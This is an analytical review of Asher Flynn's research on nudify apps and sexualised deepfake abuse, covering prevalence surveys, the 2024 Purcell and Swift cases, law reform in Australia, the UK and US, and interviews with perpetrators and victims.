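# Asher Flynn on nudify apps, generative AI and sexualised deepfake abuse

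## Who Asher Flynn is and what the tools do

Asher Flynn is a criminologist at Monash University in Melbourne who studies how people use digital technology to abuse and harass others sexually. Her recent work is about fake sexual images of real people, which artificial intelligence (AI) has made quick and cheap to produce. Monash lists her as a Vice-Chancellor's Distinguished Professor and a chief investigator at the Centre of Excellence for the Elimination of Violence Against Women, which the Australian Research Council funds until 2030. She leads the centre's research on technology-facilitated violence. She also heads a project on sexualised deepfakes in Australia, the United States and the United Kingdom with Anastasia Powell of RMIT University, Asia Eaton of Florida International University and Adrian Scott of Goldsmiths, University of London. Most of her deepfake research is joint work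 with them.

Flynn was working on plea negotiations and legal aid when, around 2015, she joined Nicola Henry's research on what most people then called revenge porn. In *Not Just 'Revenge Pornography'*, Henry, Powell and Flynn (2017) reported that one in five Australians had experienced image-based abuse. Women and men were equally likely to report it, but women were more likely to fear for their safety because of it. Most perpetrators were men the victim knew. Monash, which employs Flynn and so may be generous, credits this research with shaping bills on intimate images in the Australian Capital Territory and New South Wales. The laws in those two places matter for deepfakes because, as Powell, Scott and colleagues point out in *A multi-country study of image-based sexual abuse*, both expressly cover digitally altered images.

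She has also advised the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, which can order the removal of abusive images and enforce industry codes. The regulator funds a training program that she runs with two colleagues. She has advised Meta and the dating company Bumble, and she sits on Meta's Global Women's Safety Board. Her work with both the regulator and companies it regulates is relevant when weighing her arguments about platforms.

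Flynn makes three claims throughout her writing on deepfakes. The first is that AI tools now let people with no technical skill commit this kind of abuse. The second is that the harm is real even though the image is fake. The third is that responsibility extends beyond the person who makes the image to the developers and platforms that make the tool available. Flynn, Eaton and colleagues make all three in *There is nothing fake about the harm* (2026). The claims need different kinds of evidence. Anyone can check what a tool costs and what skills it requires, but showing harm requires testimony. The claim about responsibility is partly a moral one, so no survey will settle it, though it matters a good deal who could have intervened and did not.

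### The vocabulary

Image-based sexual abuse means taking, making, sharing or threatening to share sexual images of someone without consent, whether the images are real or fake. Flynn and her co-authors treat sexualised deepfake abuse as one form of it, which they define as making, sharing, or threatening to make or share a fake or altered sexual image of a person without consent. A threat is enough, even if no image ever appears. The broader category included fakes before AI played much part in making them. *Image-based sexual abuse victims and perpetrators* (2019), a paper from the Australian Institute of Criminology, included images that add a person's face to an existing nude.

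The role of AI in the definition is less settled. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025) defines the abuse by its use of AI, yet the study's interviews covered images made with any digital tool or software. By 2026 the wording had loosened to imagery that someone has altered or fabricated "often with assistance from" generative AI. This looseness is a minor problem in interviews, where people can explain what happened to them, but a serious one in surveys.

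The word "deepfake" blends "deep learning" and "fake". McGlynn and Toparlak (2024) object to the term because a man who made non-consensual pornography coined it, and because it contrasts fake with real in a way that does not match how women experience the images.

Three other terms come up in arguments about responsibility. A gatekeeper is a company, such as an app store, search engine or advertising platform, that controls how people reach a tool. Safety by design means building protection against misuse into a product before release. Neutralisation, an old idea in criminology, is the use of excuses to avoid guilt about breaking a norm, such as denying that anyone was hurt or blaming something else.

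### What each kind of tool needs from its user

A face-swap tool puts one person's face on another real person's body in a photo or video. The user has to supply pictures of the target and the sexual image or video that the face will go into.

A nudify app, or undress app, takes a photo of a clothed person and replaces the clothing with a generated naked body. The body is a plausible invention, since the photo holds no information about what is under the clothes. The user makes almost no choices. The University of Florida's *Tracing the online networks behind AI-generated nude images* (2026) describes the conversion as easy and the results as convincing. Because the app needs no sexual material to start from, telling people to be careful about whom they send nudes to does not protect someone who has never taken one. The 2026 paper by Flynn and colleagues finds older prevention advice inadequate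 for this reason.

Users give an image-editing chatbot a photo and a request in ordinary words. These chatbots differ from single-purpose nudify apps mainly in being general products, which millions of people use for harmless things. Whether a chatbot will undress a stranger in a photo depends on the limits its maker has set. A user may already have one open for some other reason, so they don't have to look for a specialist tool.

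Some image generators can also work from a text description alone. Steel (2026), in *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*, separates these from nudify tools. The distinction matters because a nudify tool starts from a photo of a real person, so the image it produces always depicts someone real.

### From celebrity fakes to a single photo

Deepfakes reached the public in late 2017, when a Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos with the faces of female celebrities stitched onto them (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024, *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*). He probably chose celebrities partly for a technical reason. Earlier image manipulation typically required multiple source images, specialist software and a good deal of skill, and a film star has thousands of photographs online, while a colleague or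 classmate might have a few dozen.

Open-source code then spread, and people built services around it. In their 2025 paper, Flynn and colleagues describe sites that provide the tools in return for payment or for posting the results to the site's community, as well as free and paid nudify apps. By 2023, Security Hero, which publishes cybersecurity reports, estimated that a 60-second pornographic deepfake could be made for free from one clear photograph with about 25 minutes of processing. Flynn and her co-authors rely on that estimate in 2026. By then, websites, phone apps and chatbots could all produce a realistic image from one photo within minutes.

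The pool of possible victims changes when an abuser needs only a single photo. In *No ID. No consent check. No questions*, Delaney (2026) writes that abusers once had to solicit or steal explicit pictures of teenagers but can now use a photo from social media or a school website.

So Flynn's first claim looks well supported as a statement about effort and cost. It is harder to say whether easier tools have led to more abuse, or how much more, and the survey evidence on this is poor.

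### How many people it happens to

The largest adult figure comes from Flynn's own team and predates nearly all of the tools above. In 2019, Powell, Scott and colleagues (2020), in *Image-based sexual abuse*, surveyed 6,109 people aged 16 to 64 (2,054 in Australia, 2,027 in New Zealand and 2,028 in the United Kingdom). They used an online panel with age and gender quotas that followed the census. Of those surveyed, 37.7% had experienced at least one kind of image-based sexual abuse since turning 16. Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2022), in *Deepfakes and Digitally Altered Imagery Abuse*, then looked specifically at abuse involving altered images and found that 14.1% had been victims and about 8% admitted committing it.

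Most of the cases behind the 14.1% figure, about one person in seven, probably had nothing to do with AI. Respondents answered when deepfakes were about two years old and today's generators did not exist. The definition included any digital alteration, so a head pasted onto a nude in ordinary photo software counted the same as an AI fake. The questions also covered everything since each respondent's sixteenth birthday, which for the oldest meant 48 years. Other studies have the same problem. In *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence*, Lazard, Capdevila and colleagues (2025) reviewed 64 articles and concluded that researchers so often lump deepfakes together with photo editing that prevalence is hard to state.

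Flynn's October 2026 paper gives a range for adult victimisation of roughly 1.8% to 14.1%. The top is the 2019 survey. The bottom appears to come from Umbach and colleagues, who surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in mid-2023, and if so it looks like a slip. In that survey 1.8% is the share who admitted perpetration, while 2.2% reported being victims. (The *International AI Safety Report* has its own trouble with this number. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) presents 2.2% as the share of people of whom someone had generated an image, but the figure also includes sharing and threats. Creation alone was 1.2%.)

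Moving the bottom of the range from 1.8% to 2.2% changes little. A bigger problem is that the 2023 survey by Umbach and colleagues counted only deepfake videos, which left out nudified photographs, the typical product of a nudify app. One end of the range therefore counts too much and the other too little, and the true figure for 2026 may not lie between them.

Newer perpetration figures separate AI from other editing. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a later survey in which Rebecca Umbach's team questioned 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of these, 3.2% admitted making, sharing or threatening to share AI fakes, and 1.4% admitted the same with images altered by other means. Even added together, these figures are well below the 8% from 2019, but the countries, panels and questions all differ,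 so they don't show that abuse has halved. They don't show a sharp increase either. Among Australians, the admitted rate was 2.4% for deepfake videos in the 2023 survey and 3.5% for AI images of any kind in the later one. Among Americans, it was 2.6% both times, despite the broader question. The growth may be among people too young for adult surveys, or people may not admit to it.

Complaints to the regulator show a clearer increase. Delaney reports that eSafety received 139 valid complaints about digitally altered intimate images in 2025–26, up from 52 the year before. The numbers are small, though, and victims can complain only if they know about both the image and the regulator.

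Surveys of young people give higher figures, but those figures vary widely. Thorn, an American child-safety organisation, found that 6% of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 had been victims. Steel surveyed 557 Americans aged 13 to 17 in January 2025, and 36.3% said that someone had made such an image of them without consent, while 33.2% said that someone had shared one. Steel's first figure is about six times Thorn's, though both surveys were done in the same country and the age ranges overlap. Flynn and her co-authors cite both and warn against comparing them directly, which is fair but doesn't help the reader decide which to believe. Steel showed 9,098 parents the consent form and a copy of the questions, and 967 agreed, so the families who agreed may differ from those who did not. More than half of the teenagers (55.3%) also said they had made a nudified image themselves, which is hard to reconcile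 with the rest of the literature. Thorn's figure is the safer one to use, and even that is about one young person in 17.

The evidence on who the victims are seems inconsistent. Flynn's 2026 paper cites estimates that 96% to 98% of deepfake videos online are pornographic and that about 99% of the people in them are women. Yet in the 2019 survey men were among the groups that disproportionately reported being victims, and in the ten-country survey 1.6% of men, against 0.7% of women, said that someone had made a deepfake video of them. Both sets of findings can be true, because the estimates cover videos on public websites, where celebrities feature heavily, while the surveys count only people who know that a fake of them exists. Powell and colleagues note that closed online groups trade mostly in images of women and girls, so images of a woman may circulate for years without her knowing to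 report them.

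## The 2024 essays on fake images of Georgie Purcell and Taylor Swift

On 29 January 2024 Channel Nine's evening news ran a story about duck hunting with a picture of Georgie Purcell, an Animal Justice Party member of the Victorian parliament. Purcell wore a dress in the original newspaper photo, but Nine's version showed her in a top and skirt, with a bare midriff and, she said, larger breasts. Nine apologised, and its news director blamed "automation by Photoshop" during resizing, according to RNZ's *Nine apologises for using digitally altered image of Animal Justice Party MP* (2024). Adobe, which makes Photoshop, replied that any such change "would have required human intervention and approval", according to The New Daily's *Adobe casts doubt on Nine’s photo-editing excuse* (2024).

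The other case that month was deliberate. Fake pornographic pictures of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, formerly Twitter. Users saw one of them 47 million times before X removed it after about 17 hours, according to *Outrage over deepfake porn images of Taylor Swift* (2024), an AFP report in the Jamaica Observer. In *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*, 404 Media traced the pictures to the message board 4chan and to a Telegram channel where people were making sexual images of celebrities with Designer, Microsoft's general-purpose image generator. Microsoft then added protections to Designer but said it could not confirm that anyone had made the Swift pictures with it, according to DT Next's *Microsoft introduces more protections to AI tool that created Taylor Swift deepfakes*.

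Flynn and her three co-authors wrote an essay around each case. *Whether of politicians, pop stars or teenage girls, sexualized deepfakes* (Powell, Scott and colleagues, 2024) starts from the Purcell case, and Flynn is its third author. The second essay, with Flynn as first author, starts from the Swift case. 360info, which syndicates articles by academics, published it, and Monash Lens republished it in April as *Legal loopholes don’t help victims of sexualised deepfakes abuse*. The essays contain two errors involving numbers, neither of which affects the argument. The second essay describes millions of images of Swift flooding social media, but the news reports described millions of views of one post. Both essays give the age range of the 2019 survey as 16 to 84, but the upper limit was 64.

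### Learning from sexist pictures

Powell and colleagues write that image tools learn from material people have already produced, and that anyone who searches the internet for "women" can see which looks people favour. A tool that edits a photo of a woman may therefore make her younger, slimmer, curvier or less clothed without anyone asking for that. They compare this with facial recognition software that has misidentified suspects because of racial and gender bias.

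They say they did not know whether AI had altered the Purcell photo. Better evidence comes from a small test the journalist Cam Wilson ran for Crikey. Wilson used photos of Purcell and five party leaders, cropped just below the chest, and had Photoshop's generative fill generate the lower half. He left the text prompt blank and looked at the first three suggestions each time. The three men always got matching suits, or full-length trousers under their T-shirts. Purcell got something like bikini briefs. Jacinta Allan, the Victorian premier, got briefs too, and Pauline Hanson got a short dress in one picture and a bare midriff in another. Photoshop added trousers to only one photo of a woman, which showed Allan in a blouse.

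Wilson called the test far from scientific, and it covered only six politicians. The crop also matters. T.J. Thomson, who researches visual communication at RMIT University, pointed out that Photoshop only has to extend the dress when a photo reaches the hips, but must generate much more when the photo stops at the neck or mid-torso. That could explain Purcell's midriff, and her breasts too if Nine's crop was high enough, but not why Photoshop showed the men in trousers.

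So bias in the tool is plausible, but "society" is too vague an explanation for it. A Photoshop user pointed out in a comment under Wilson's article that Adobe trains the feature on its own library of stock photographs, which leans towards what appeals to advertisers. Adobe could have chosen different training images or corrected the slant before release.

Bias of this kind has little to do with the Swift images, whose makers wanted pornography. A nudify app undresses women because its developers built it to undress people, not because its training pictures were imbalanced.

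### "Morally neutral" technology

The essay's next step is harder to follow because Powell and colleagues write that technology "is morally neutral" and "can take neither credit nor blame", but then put a "clear onus" on developers, platforms and websites to build in safety by design. They also want platforms to act against both the images and the technologies that can make them.

Whether these claims fit together depends on what "neutral" means. If it means only that software has no intentions and so can't be blamed, the claim is true and helps the authors' argument. Blame then has to fall on people, who may include those who built and sold the tool as well as the person who used it. But "neutral" more often means that a tool is equally suited to good and bad uses, so any harm is the user's fault. That meaning is convenient for toolmakers, but it conflicts with the first half of the same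 essay, because a feature that dresses men in trousers and women in briefs is biased before any user makes a choice.

The gap between the two meanings is manageable for a general-purpose product. Microsoft could add protections to Designer without changing its other functions, although it did so only after the harm, which is the reverse of safety by design. A nudify app has no other functions to preserve. Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, read some of the apps' descriptions to a Senate inquiry in 2024, including one that began "Nudify any girl with the power of AI". She found it hard to conceive of a purpose for such apps "outside of the nefarious", according to the Parliament of Australia's *Key Issues*, a chapter of the inquiry's report.

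Some adults might want to undress a photo of themselves or of a willing partner, and an app could check identity and consent first. That would be a real safeguard, but it would also turn away most of the customers that a slogan about "any girl" is meant to attract. Safety by design is good advice for the makers of general image tools, but for nudify apps it comes close to telling the maker not to sell the product. Removal, the authors' other demand, makes more sense for these apps. Flynn called for it at the same inquiry, where she said there was "no place" for nudify apps to advertise freely on social media and that companies should remove apps that promote criminally harmful behaviour.

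Her later work moves further from treating the technology as neutral. In their September 2025 paper, Flynn and colleagues still write that "humans ultimately decide" to commit this abuse, but they argue that developers and hosts should answer to community standards. In Monash Lens' *Inside the minds of deepfake abusers* (2025), Flynn says that the new tools, together with the acceptance of face-swapping as harmless fun, give "access and motivation to a broader range of people". A neutral tool can give access, but the claim about motivation is stronger because it implies that some people want to make these images only because the tool exists.

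By October 2026, Flynn and colleagues no longer use the word "neutral". They treat the abuse as an issue of governance and accountability, "rather than solely a problem of individual offending". They hold AI developers, platform operators and technology companies partly responsible because their design decisions shape the opportunities for abuse. They also support transparency duties, content moderation and restrictions on technologies "designed primarily for abusive purposes".

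The later papers change only the emphasis on who is responsible. The February 2024 essay already assigned duties to developers and platforms, and the 2026 work still holds perpetrators responsible. The shift on neutrality looks more like a change of view, since a tool designed mainly for abuse is neutral only in the limited sense that nobody can prosecute it. This isn't enough to conclude that Flynn's own view changed, because Powell was lead author of the essay with the line about neutrality and Flynn was lead author of the later papers.

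The later position is better, though it requires someone to decide what a tool is "primarily" for, and sellers can make that difficult. Inman Grant told the Senate inquiry about a network of nudify apps, uncovered by the investigative group Bellingcat, whose shared owner disguised their main purpose to avoid enforcement.

### Would a ban on making fakes stop the advertising?

The second essay is mostly about law. According to the essay, in early 2024 every Australian state and territory except Tasmania had laws that covered sharing a sexualised deepfake of an adult without consent, or threatening to share one. Only Victoria specifically banned making one. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 also covered sharing and threats but not creation. The United States had no federal law on sharing or creating them, though Hawaii, Louisiana and Texas had banned creation.

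One reason to ban the creation of sexualised deepfakes is that making one wrongs the person in it, even if it is never shared. In their evidence to the Senate inquiry, McGlynn and Toparlak compared it to voyeurism, which can be a crime even if the victim never finds out and the voyeur never meant to show anyone. *Deepfake porn*, another 2024 essay in The Conversation, rejects the common defence that a private fake is only a sexual fantasy, because hackers can leak a digital file or its creator can later decide to share it. The voyeurism comparison is a stronger argument because it doesn't depend on the risk of later sharing.

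Flynn and her co-authors also argue that making creation illegal "would likely reduce the capacity" for nudify apps to advertise. They give this argument only one sentence, but it depends on several steps. A ban would make ordinary use of a nudify app a crime, so an advertisement for the app would promote a crime. Platforms would then refuse the advertisement to avoid liability or embarrassment, and fewer people would come across the app. *Deepfake porn* extends the reasoning to payment firms, app stores and Google's search results. Inman Grant's evidence gives it some support, since she told the inquiry that many US-based companies "will not act unless it is strictly illegal".

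The argument is weak where it infers the advertiser's crime from the user's. A law against creating an image applies to whoever creates it and doesn't automatically make anyone else liable for an advertisement. An app's terms can also require users to upload only pictures of people who have agreed, whatever its slogans suggest. A government that wants to stop the advertisements could ban them directly, or ban the tools, as some have since moved to do.

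The essay also contains some evidence against its own inference. Victoria and Texas already banned creation. Making a sexual image of a child was already a crime throughout Australia, and a nudify app can be used on a schoolgirl's photo as easily as on an adult's. Yet, according to the essay, nudify apps were advertising freely on Instagram and X, and a Google search in Australia for "free deepnude apps" returned about 712,000 results. Google's count would include news stories and warnings, so it is a poor guide to the number of apps. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a global platform might ignore one state's law and still respond to a national one.

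It is also unclear whether the apps were available because they were legal. Google told the inquiry that its app store already prohibited apps containing non-consensual sexual deepfakes, but Inman Grant said she was not seeing consistent enforcement of such policies. She said Apple's rules forbid apps with pornography, yet her staff had found some while Apple's representatives were in the room. Companies that neglect their own rules may need the threat of a fine, which a law aimed at users does not provide. Platforms have since restricted nudify advertising, demoted the apps in search and sued some of their makers. Flynn and colleagues welcome these steps in the 2026 paper. Most of the large platforms are American, and the main federal law there still doesn't make creating sexual deepfakes a crime.

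### The law since then

Within months, Australia's federal parliament passed a law targeting the sharing of sexual deepfakes. The *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024* took effect on 3 September 2024 and replaced an offence that applied only to "private sexual material". Federal prosecutors had warned that the old offence would generally not cover a face pasted onto a public pornographic video, because neither the face nor the video carries an expectation of privacy.

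Under the new offence, anyone who uses a phone or internet service to transmit sexual material of an adult faces up to six years in prison if they know that the person does not consent, or are reckless about it. Giving no thought to consent counts as recklessness. The offence covers both real and fake material, and the maximum rises to seven years if the sender also created or altered it. Making a fake without transmitting it is not an offence under this Act.

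The Attorney-General's Department told the inquiry that the constitution limits the federal government's power in this area and that the states usually deal with creation alone. Michael Bradley, another witness, thought the federal power would cover creation because making AI images requires an internet service. In the Parliament of Australia's *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Bill 2024* (2024), the committee recommended that the country's attorneys-general continue work on matching offences for creation and for threats. New South Wales has since passed its own law, which covers both production and distribution, according to Mondaq's *The offence of producing or distributing deepfake porn without consent in NSW*.

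The UK government announced in January 2025 that it would criminalise creating fake intimate images. Hörnle, in *Deepfakes and the Law*, called this an important step but said it would not fully protect victims by itself. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then made it an offence in England and Wales to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The offence took effect in early 2026. It therefore covers people who ask someone more skilled to make the image, whom a ban on creation alone might miss.

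In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic fakes. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Like the Australian Act, it does not criminalise making a fake of an adult and keeping it private. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026 and sent to the House, would let victims sue for damages.

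### Possession

In the 2025 paper, Flynn and colleagues go further and see merit in governments exploring laws against possession, as well as creation and threats. They argue that the absence of such laws may make the images seem normal and the harm seem small. They knew of no law anywhere against possessing or seeking out sexual deepfakes of adults, but South Korea's National Assembly had passed one in September 2024, with up to three years in prison for possessing or watching them.

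The Senate inquiry heard objections to the narrower federal bill that would apply more strongly to a possession offence. The Law Council of Australia warned that broad drafting could catch innocuous conduct and leave police and prosecutors to decide what counts as a crime. A possession offence could catch a member of a WhatsApp group who has a fake on their phone because somebody else posted it, without knowing that it is fake or that the woman never agreed. It could also catch victims, who may keep copies as evidence. The Law Council also said that young people are over-represented in offences of producing and sharing sexual images, and that a finding of guilt can cause them lifelong difficulties. Flynn shared some of that concern and told the inquiry that, with penalties this severe, prosecuting a child should require the approval of the Director of Public Prosecutions.

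Careful drafting could address much of this, for example by requiring proof that the person knew there was no consent. Jonathan Clough, a law professor who gave evidence, suggested an offence of accessing the material, like the one for child exploitation material. This offence would be easier to justify than one of simple possession if it applied only to people who had searched for the material.

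It is less clear how many more people a possession law would cover. All ten perpetrators in Flynn's interviews had both made and shared images. Sharing was already illegal in most of Australia, and none reported a legal penalty. Interviews with ten volunteers can't show how many other people make fakes without sharing them.

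## Interviews with people who made fake images and people shown in them

Flynn's team interviewed 25 Australian adults in June 2024. Ten were perpetrators, and 15 were victims of fake sexual images or of threats to make or share them. Flynn and colleagues published a paper on motives in September 2025 and a second paper, mainly about harm, in October 2026. Both papers use the same 25 interviews, so the second doesn't count as confirmation of the first.

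A recruitment company found participants by inviting people in its database who had agreed to hear about research. The researchers don't know how many people it invited. Thirty-three people said they qualified, and 25 took part for a small payment. The interviews took place over Zoom, with sound only, and lasted 48 minutes on average. Where possible, a man interviewed the men and a woman interviewed the women, because male perpetrators in the team's earlier research had told male interviewers more.

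Eight of the perpetrators were men, and 11 of the victims were women. Flynn and colleagues warn against treating that split as evidence of who is affected. A survey of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States, led by Nicola Henry, supports their warning. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reports that 10.2% of the men and 3.8% of the women surveyed said they had experienced this abuse since turning 18.

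It would also be a mistake to count the quotations, because the two papers use at least eleven pseudonyms for ten perpetrators. The 2025 paper attributes a remark about not seeing "her side of it" to Deon, and the 2026 paper attributes it to John, who is presumably the same man.

### Four motives

All ten perpetrators had made and shared fake images, and one had also threatened to share them. Seven had also abused real images. They mostly sent the fakes through private messages and group chats, though some used social media or dating apps, and one man, Luca, had them printed on T-shirts. Nine victims said someone had made a fake image of them, eight said someone had shared one, eight said someone had threatened to make one, and seven said someone had threatened to share one. Many reported more than one of these.

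Flynn and colleagues found four motives: money, curiosity, causing harm and approval from peers. Only victims mentioned money, in four of the 15 interviews. Zainab had a friendly video call with a woman she had met on Facebook, then received fake sexual images of herself and a threat to send them to her friends unless she paid. Lincoln refused to pay, and the images went to at least one of his friends. Professional extortionists are unlikely to join an Australian research panel, which probably explains why no perpetrator mentioned money. The interviews therefore contain no account of this extortion from the people who commit it.

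Curiosity came up only among the perpetrators. One, Nova, described a "little God like buzz" at being able to create such a thing. The motive was especially common among those over 35, who had grown up without tools like these. But curiosity about a tool explains very little of what they did. They could have satisfied it by making a picture from a photo of themselves and looking at the result, but all ten went on to share the images they made. Curiosity was also rarely anyone's only motive.

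Both groups talked about causing harm, always in connection with a partner, a former partner or someone who had turned down a romantic advance. Eugene made fake dating profiles of the man who had left him and put fake nudes in the profiles' private folders. Jesse sent altered images of a former partner, who was also his employee, to WhatsApp groups connected with their workplace and to one that included her adult daughter.

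Peer approval was the other motive both groups described. Luca made sexual pictures of male friends for bucks' parties (stag nights), and Idris made them of a friend whom others teased for "acting a bit gay". Louis recalled his friends asking "How'd you do that?" The authors explain this through male peer support theory, which holds that some men abuse women partly because their friends make it feel normal and reward it. The theory fits Louis well. It fits Luca and Idris less well because their targets were men, so the authors extend it by arguing that mocking a man as gay also raises the standing of the men who laugh. That seems plausible, and such jokes may partly explain why so many men in Henry's survey reported being victims.

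Louis's friends admired his skill, although according to the same papers the tools require almost none. Perhaps the tools were still new enough in 2024 for the results to impress people. If so, makers should get less admiration as more people learn how the pictures are made, though making them as a cruel joke may remain just as appealing.

The public summary of the study describes a younger group than the one the team interviewed. In Monash University's *New report uncovers perpetrator and victim perspectives on sexualised deepfake abuse*, Flynn says that "some young men" see nothing unusual in these images and encourage each other to make them, for friendship or status. The perpetrators interviewed were aged 22 to 53, with an average age of 36.9. Some were young men, so the statement isn't false, but a reader would probably picture students. The 2025 paper refers to "certain male peer groups"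 and gives no age. Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) is a better source on younger people because it surveyed those aged 13 to 20, though few admitted making fakes of others. Those few also described the tools as easy to get.

### Is easy technology an excuse or a cause?

Luca had no special tool or training when he started. He "literally Googled it", clicked on one of the results and put in a photo, and the site generated the image. Flynn and colleagues call this "digital drift", a term from earlier criminology that they apply to people who slide into abuse without much planning because the technology makes each step easy. Malik, another perpetrator, said he didn't worry about what he had done until he went home and had to think about it.

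Luca's account is good evidence that the image took little effort to make once he had the idea. It is weaker evidence that the technology gave him the idea, since a person who searches for such a site already wants the picture. The word "drift" fits two other perpetrators better. Danica said that she and others went onto an app and "played around", and Deon got involved partly because he used AI tools at work and found them interesting.

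Flynn and colleagues also count talk about easy tools as neutralisation, which is a difficulty because they make a similar argument themselves. Neutralisation theory dates from the 1950s and lists five kinds of excuse: denying responsibility, denying injury, denying that there is a real victim, attacking one's critics and appealing to a higher loyalty. The researchers heard many such excuses. Malik accepted that a fake could compromise some people but said that in his case "it was fine". Deon's online group decided that a member's former girlfriend was "fair game" because she had put pictures on OnlyFans, a subscription site where many people sell sexual content. When perpetrators said that AI made the images easy to create, the researchers classed this as denying responsibility. Yet they also argue that commercial AI tools have helped give people who might not otherwise have done this "the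 capacity, and motivation, to do so".

They answer that "Accessibility and ease should not remove the onus from perpetrators." This is right about blame, since blaming a toolmaker doesn't make the user any less to blame. A shop that leaves its till open makes theft more likely, but the thief is still guilty, and someone can still tell the shop to close the till. John Twomey, a psychologist who studies deepfake abuse, puts more weight on the user in University College Cork's *World-first tool reduces harmful engagement with AI-generated explicit images* (2026). He objects to people blaming the chatbot Grok for sexual images that users decided to make. His colleague Gillian Murphy adds in the same statement that educating users does not relieve platforms and regulators of their responsibilities, which is close to Flynn's position.

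The answer does not address a weakness in the evidence, though. The evidence that easy tools caused these ten people's behaviour is largely what they said about it, and the authors treat some of the same remarks as self-serving. The authors need a reason to believe the remarks in one place and discount them in another.

Reading the quotations literally removes part of the problem. The perpetrators describe the tools as easy to use, and Malik calls that "quite scary", but in the published extracts nobody blames the tool or says that ease made the abuse acceptable. The researchers interpret the remarks as shifting blame, perhaps because of passages they didn't publish. The remarks are believable as descriptions of the tools, because anyone can check how the tools work.

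Nobody can check what these people would have done if the tools had been harder to use. Seven had already abused real images, which requires no AI, so several might have found another way to humiliate someone. Testing the causal claim would require comparing them with people who had the same apps but never used them for abuse, and the study includes no such group. The 2026 paper states that its findings should not be taken as evidence of causal relationships, and the same caution should apply to the claim about "motivation" in the 2025 paper.

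The interviews are also limited as a test of neutralisation theory, which is most interesting as an account of what people tell themselves beforehand, when an excuse can make the act easier. Interviews record what people say afterwards, when the same excuse may only protect their self-respect. *The Development and Validation of the Deepfake Myth Acceptance Scale (DMAS)* reports on a larger sample of 1,080 people across three studies. Belief in claims such as "fake videos aren't harmful because they are fake" correlated moderately with having engaged in deepfake abuse and with intending to do so. This makes it less likely that the excuses are peculiar to the ten volunteers interviewed, but a correlation doesn't show whether the beliefs came before the abuse.

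According to the authors, the lack of punishment also made the behaviour seem less serious. No perpetrator reported a legal penalty, and only one said that his victim had threatened to go to the police. Three victims tried to report the abuse, without result. Kim reported it twice and was told to change her phone number, while an officer told Talia to delete the photo. Prosecutors have since used the 2024 federal law, and the first man charged under it pleaded guilty in April 2026 to altering a young woman's graduation photo, among other offences, according to Mamamia's *'I was not yours to expose.'* (2026).

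### Having to prove that an image is fake

Much of the harm victims described resembles the harm from real intimate images. Stella drank heavily and became depressed. Kim, who worked with children in a small town, gave up social media and feared for her job. She also received threats against herself and her mother. Several victims could not find out who had seen the pictures. Kim said that "the unknown stuff kills you as much as the image that goes out."

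Flynn and colleagues argue that fakes cause an additional harm because the person shown has to prove that the image isn't real. Stella did not want to explain herself to a male police officer and asked, "How do I prove that's not me?" Her former partner had sent her the pictures, told her they were of her, and said nobody else would know the difference. The researchers regard this as gaslighting, an attempt to make someone doubt their own grip on reality. Taylor found a fake OnlyFans page in her name that mixed her own photos with images of her face on another woman's naked body. One of her managers followed the page, and when she told him it was fake, he said he had thought it was her side hustle.

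This is the most original finding in the two papers, and its logic is sound. Unlike a woman whose real picture has leaked, a woman in a fake can truthfully deny that the picture is of her, but she then has to persuade an employer or a police officer, and she may have to do it again each time the picture turns up. The authors also cite experiments in which people kept relying on deepfakes even after being told they were fake, so a successful denial may not undo the damage.

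The burden is less clearly a product of AI. Someone with an ordinary photo editor could have put Stella's face on a pornographic picture twenty years ago, and the study included fakes made with any digital tool. AI probably makes the problem more common and the pictures harder to disprove. The claim that the harm is distinctive also rests on comparing these interviews with earlier research on real images, since the team did not ask people whose real images had leaked the same questions.

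The harm also doesn't depend on anyone being fooled. Poppy felt violated and exposed by seeing something of her "that wasn't me", a complaint that would apply even if every viewer knew it was fake. Idris, however, thought a fake was harmful if its maker wanted people to believe it but harmless if it was "clearly done as a joke".

### Whose harm do other people take seriously?

In November 2024, the same four researchers ran an experiment on public attitudes, reported in *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations* (Eaton, Scott and colleagues). They showed each of 1,925 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia one AI-generated nude image of a Black, East Asian or white woman or man. None of the images showed a real person. The researchers asked participants to imagine that someone had taken a clothed photo from social media, run it through an undressing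 app and posted the result. Participants then rated the victim's blame, the perpetrator's responsibility and the harm to the victim on scales from 1 to 5.

Most people thought the harm was serious regardless of the victim's gender. The average rating for harm from creating the image was 4.17 when it showed a woman and 4.04 when it showed a man. For sharing it, the averages were 4.22 and 4.07. These gaps are small. The paper gives an effect size (eta squared) of 0.02 for each, which would mean the victim's gender explained 2% of the variation in ratings, but the test statistics printed beside it imply less than 1%.

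The rater's gender made more difference. Men rated the harm from creation at 3.98 and women at 4.23, with a similar gap for sharing. Gender explained 3% to 4% of the variation in these ratings. Men also held perpetrators slightly less responsible than women did. Americans blamed victims more and saw less harm than the British and Australians did.

The victim's race had no overall effect. However, American participants rated the harm of creating an image of a Black woman at 3.78, compared with 4.05 for an East Asian woman and 4.11 for a white woman (an effect size of 0.03). The researchers found no such difference for sharing, for male victims, or among British and Australian participants. Flynn and colleagues overstate this result when they summarise the experiment in their 2026 paper, presenting the lower rating for Black women as a finding from all three countries. The experiment supported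 only four of its twelve hypotheses, and it only partly supported the one about lower ratings for Black women.

Eaton and colleagues attribute the lower ratings for men to a stereotype, since the scenario was identical for men and women. Participants may also have reasonably guessed that women are harmed more. According to Xinhua, women in Henry's survey reported the abuse less often than men but suffered greater harm, including more fear for their safety. The difference in ratings, about 0.13 on a five-point scale, is too small to show that the public fails to take male victims seriously.

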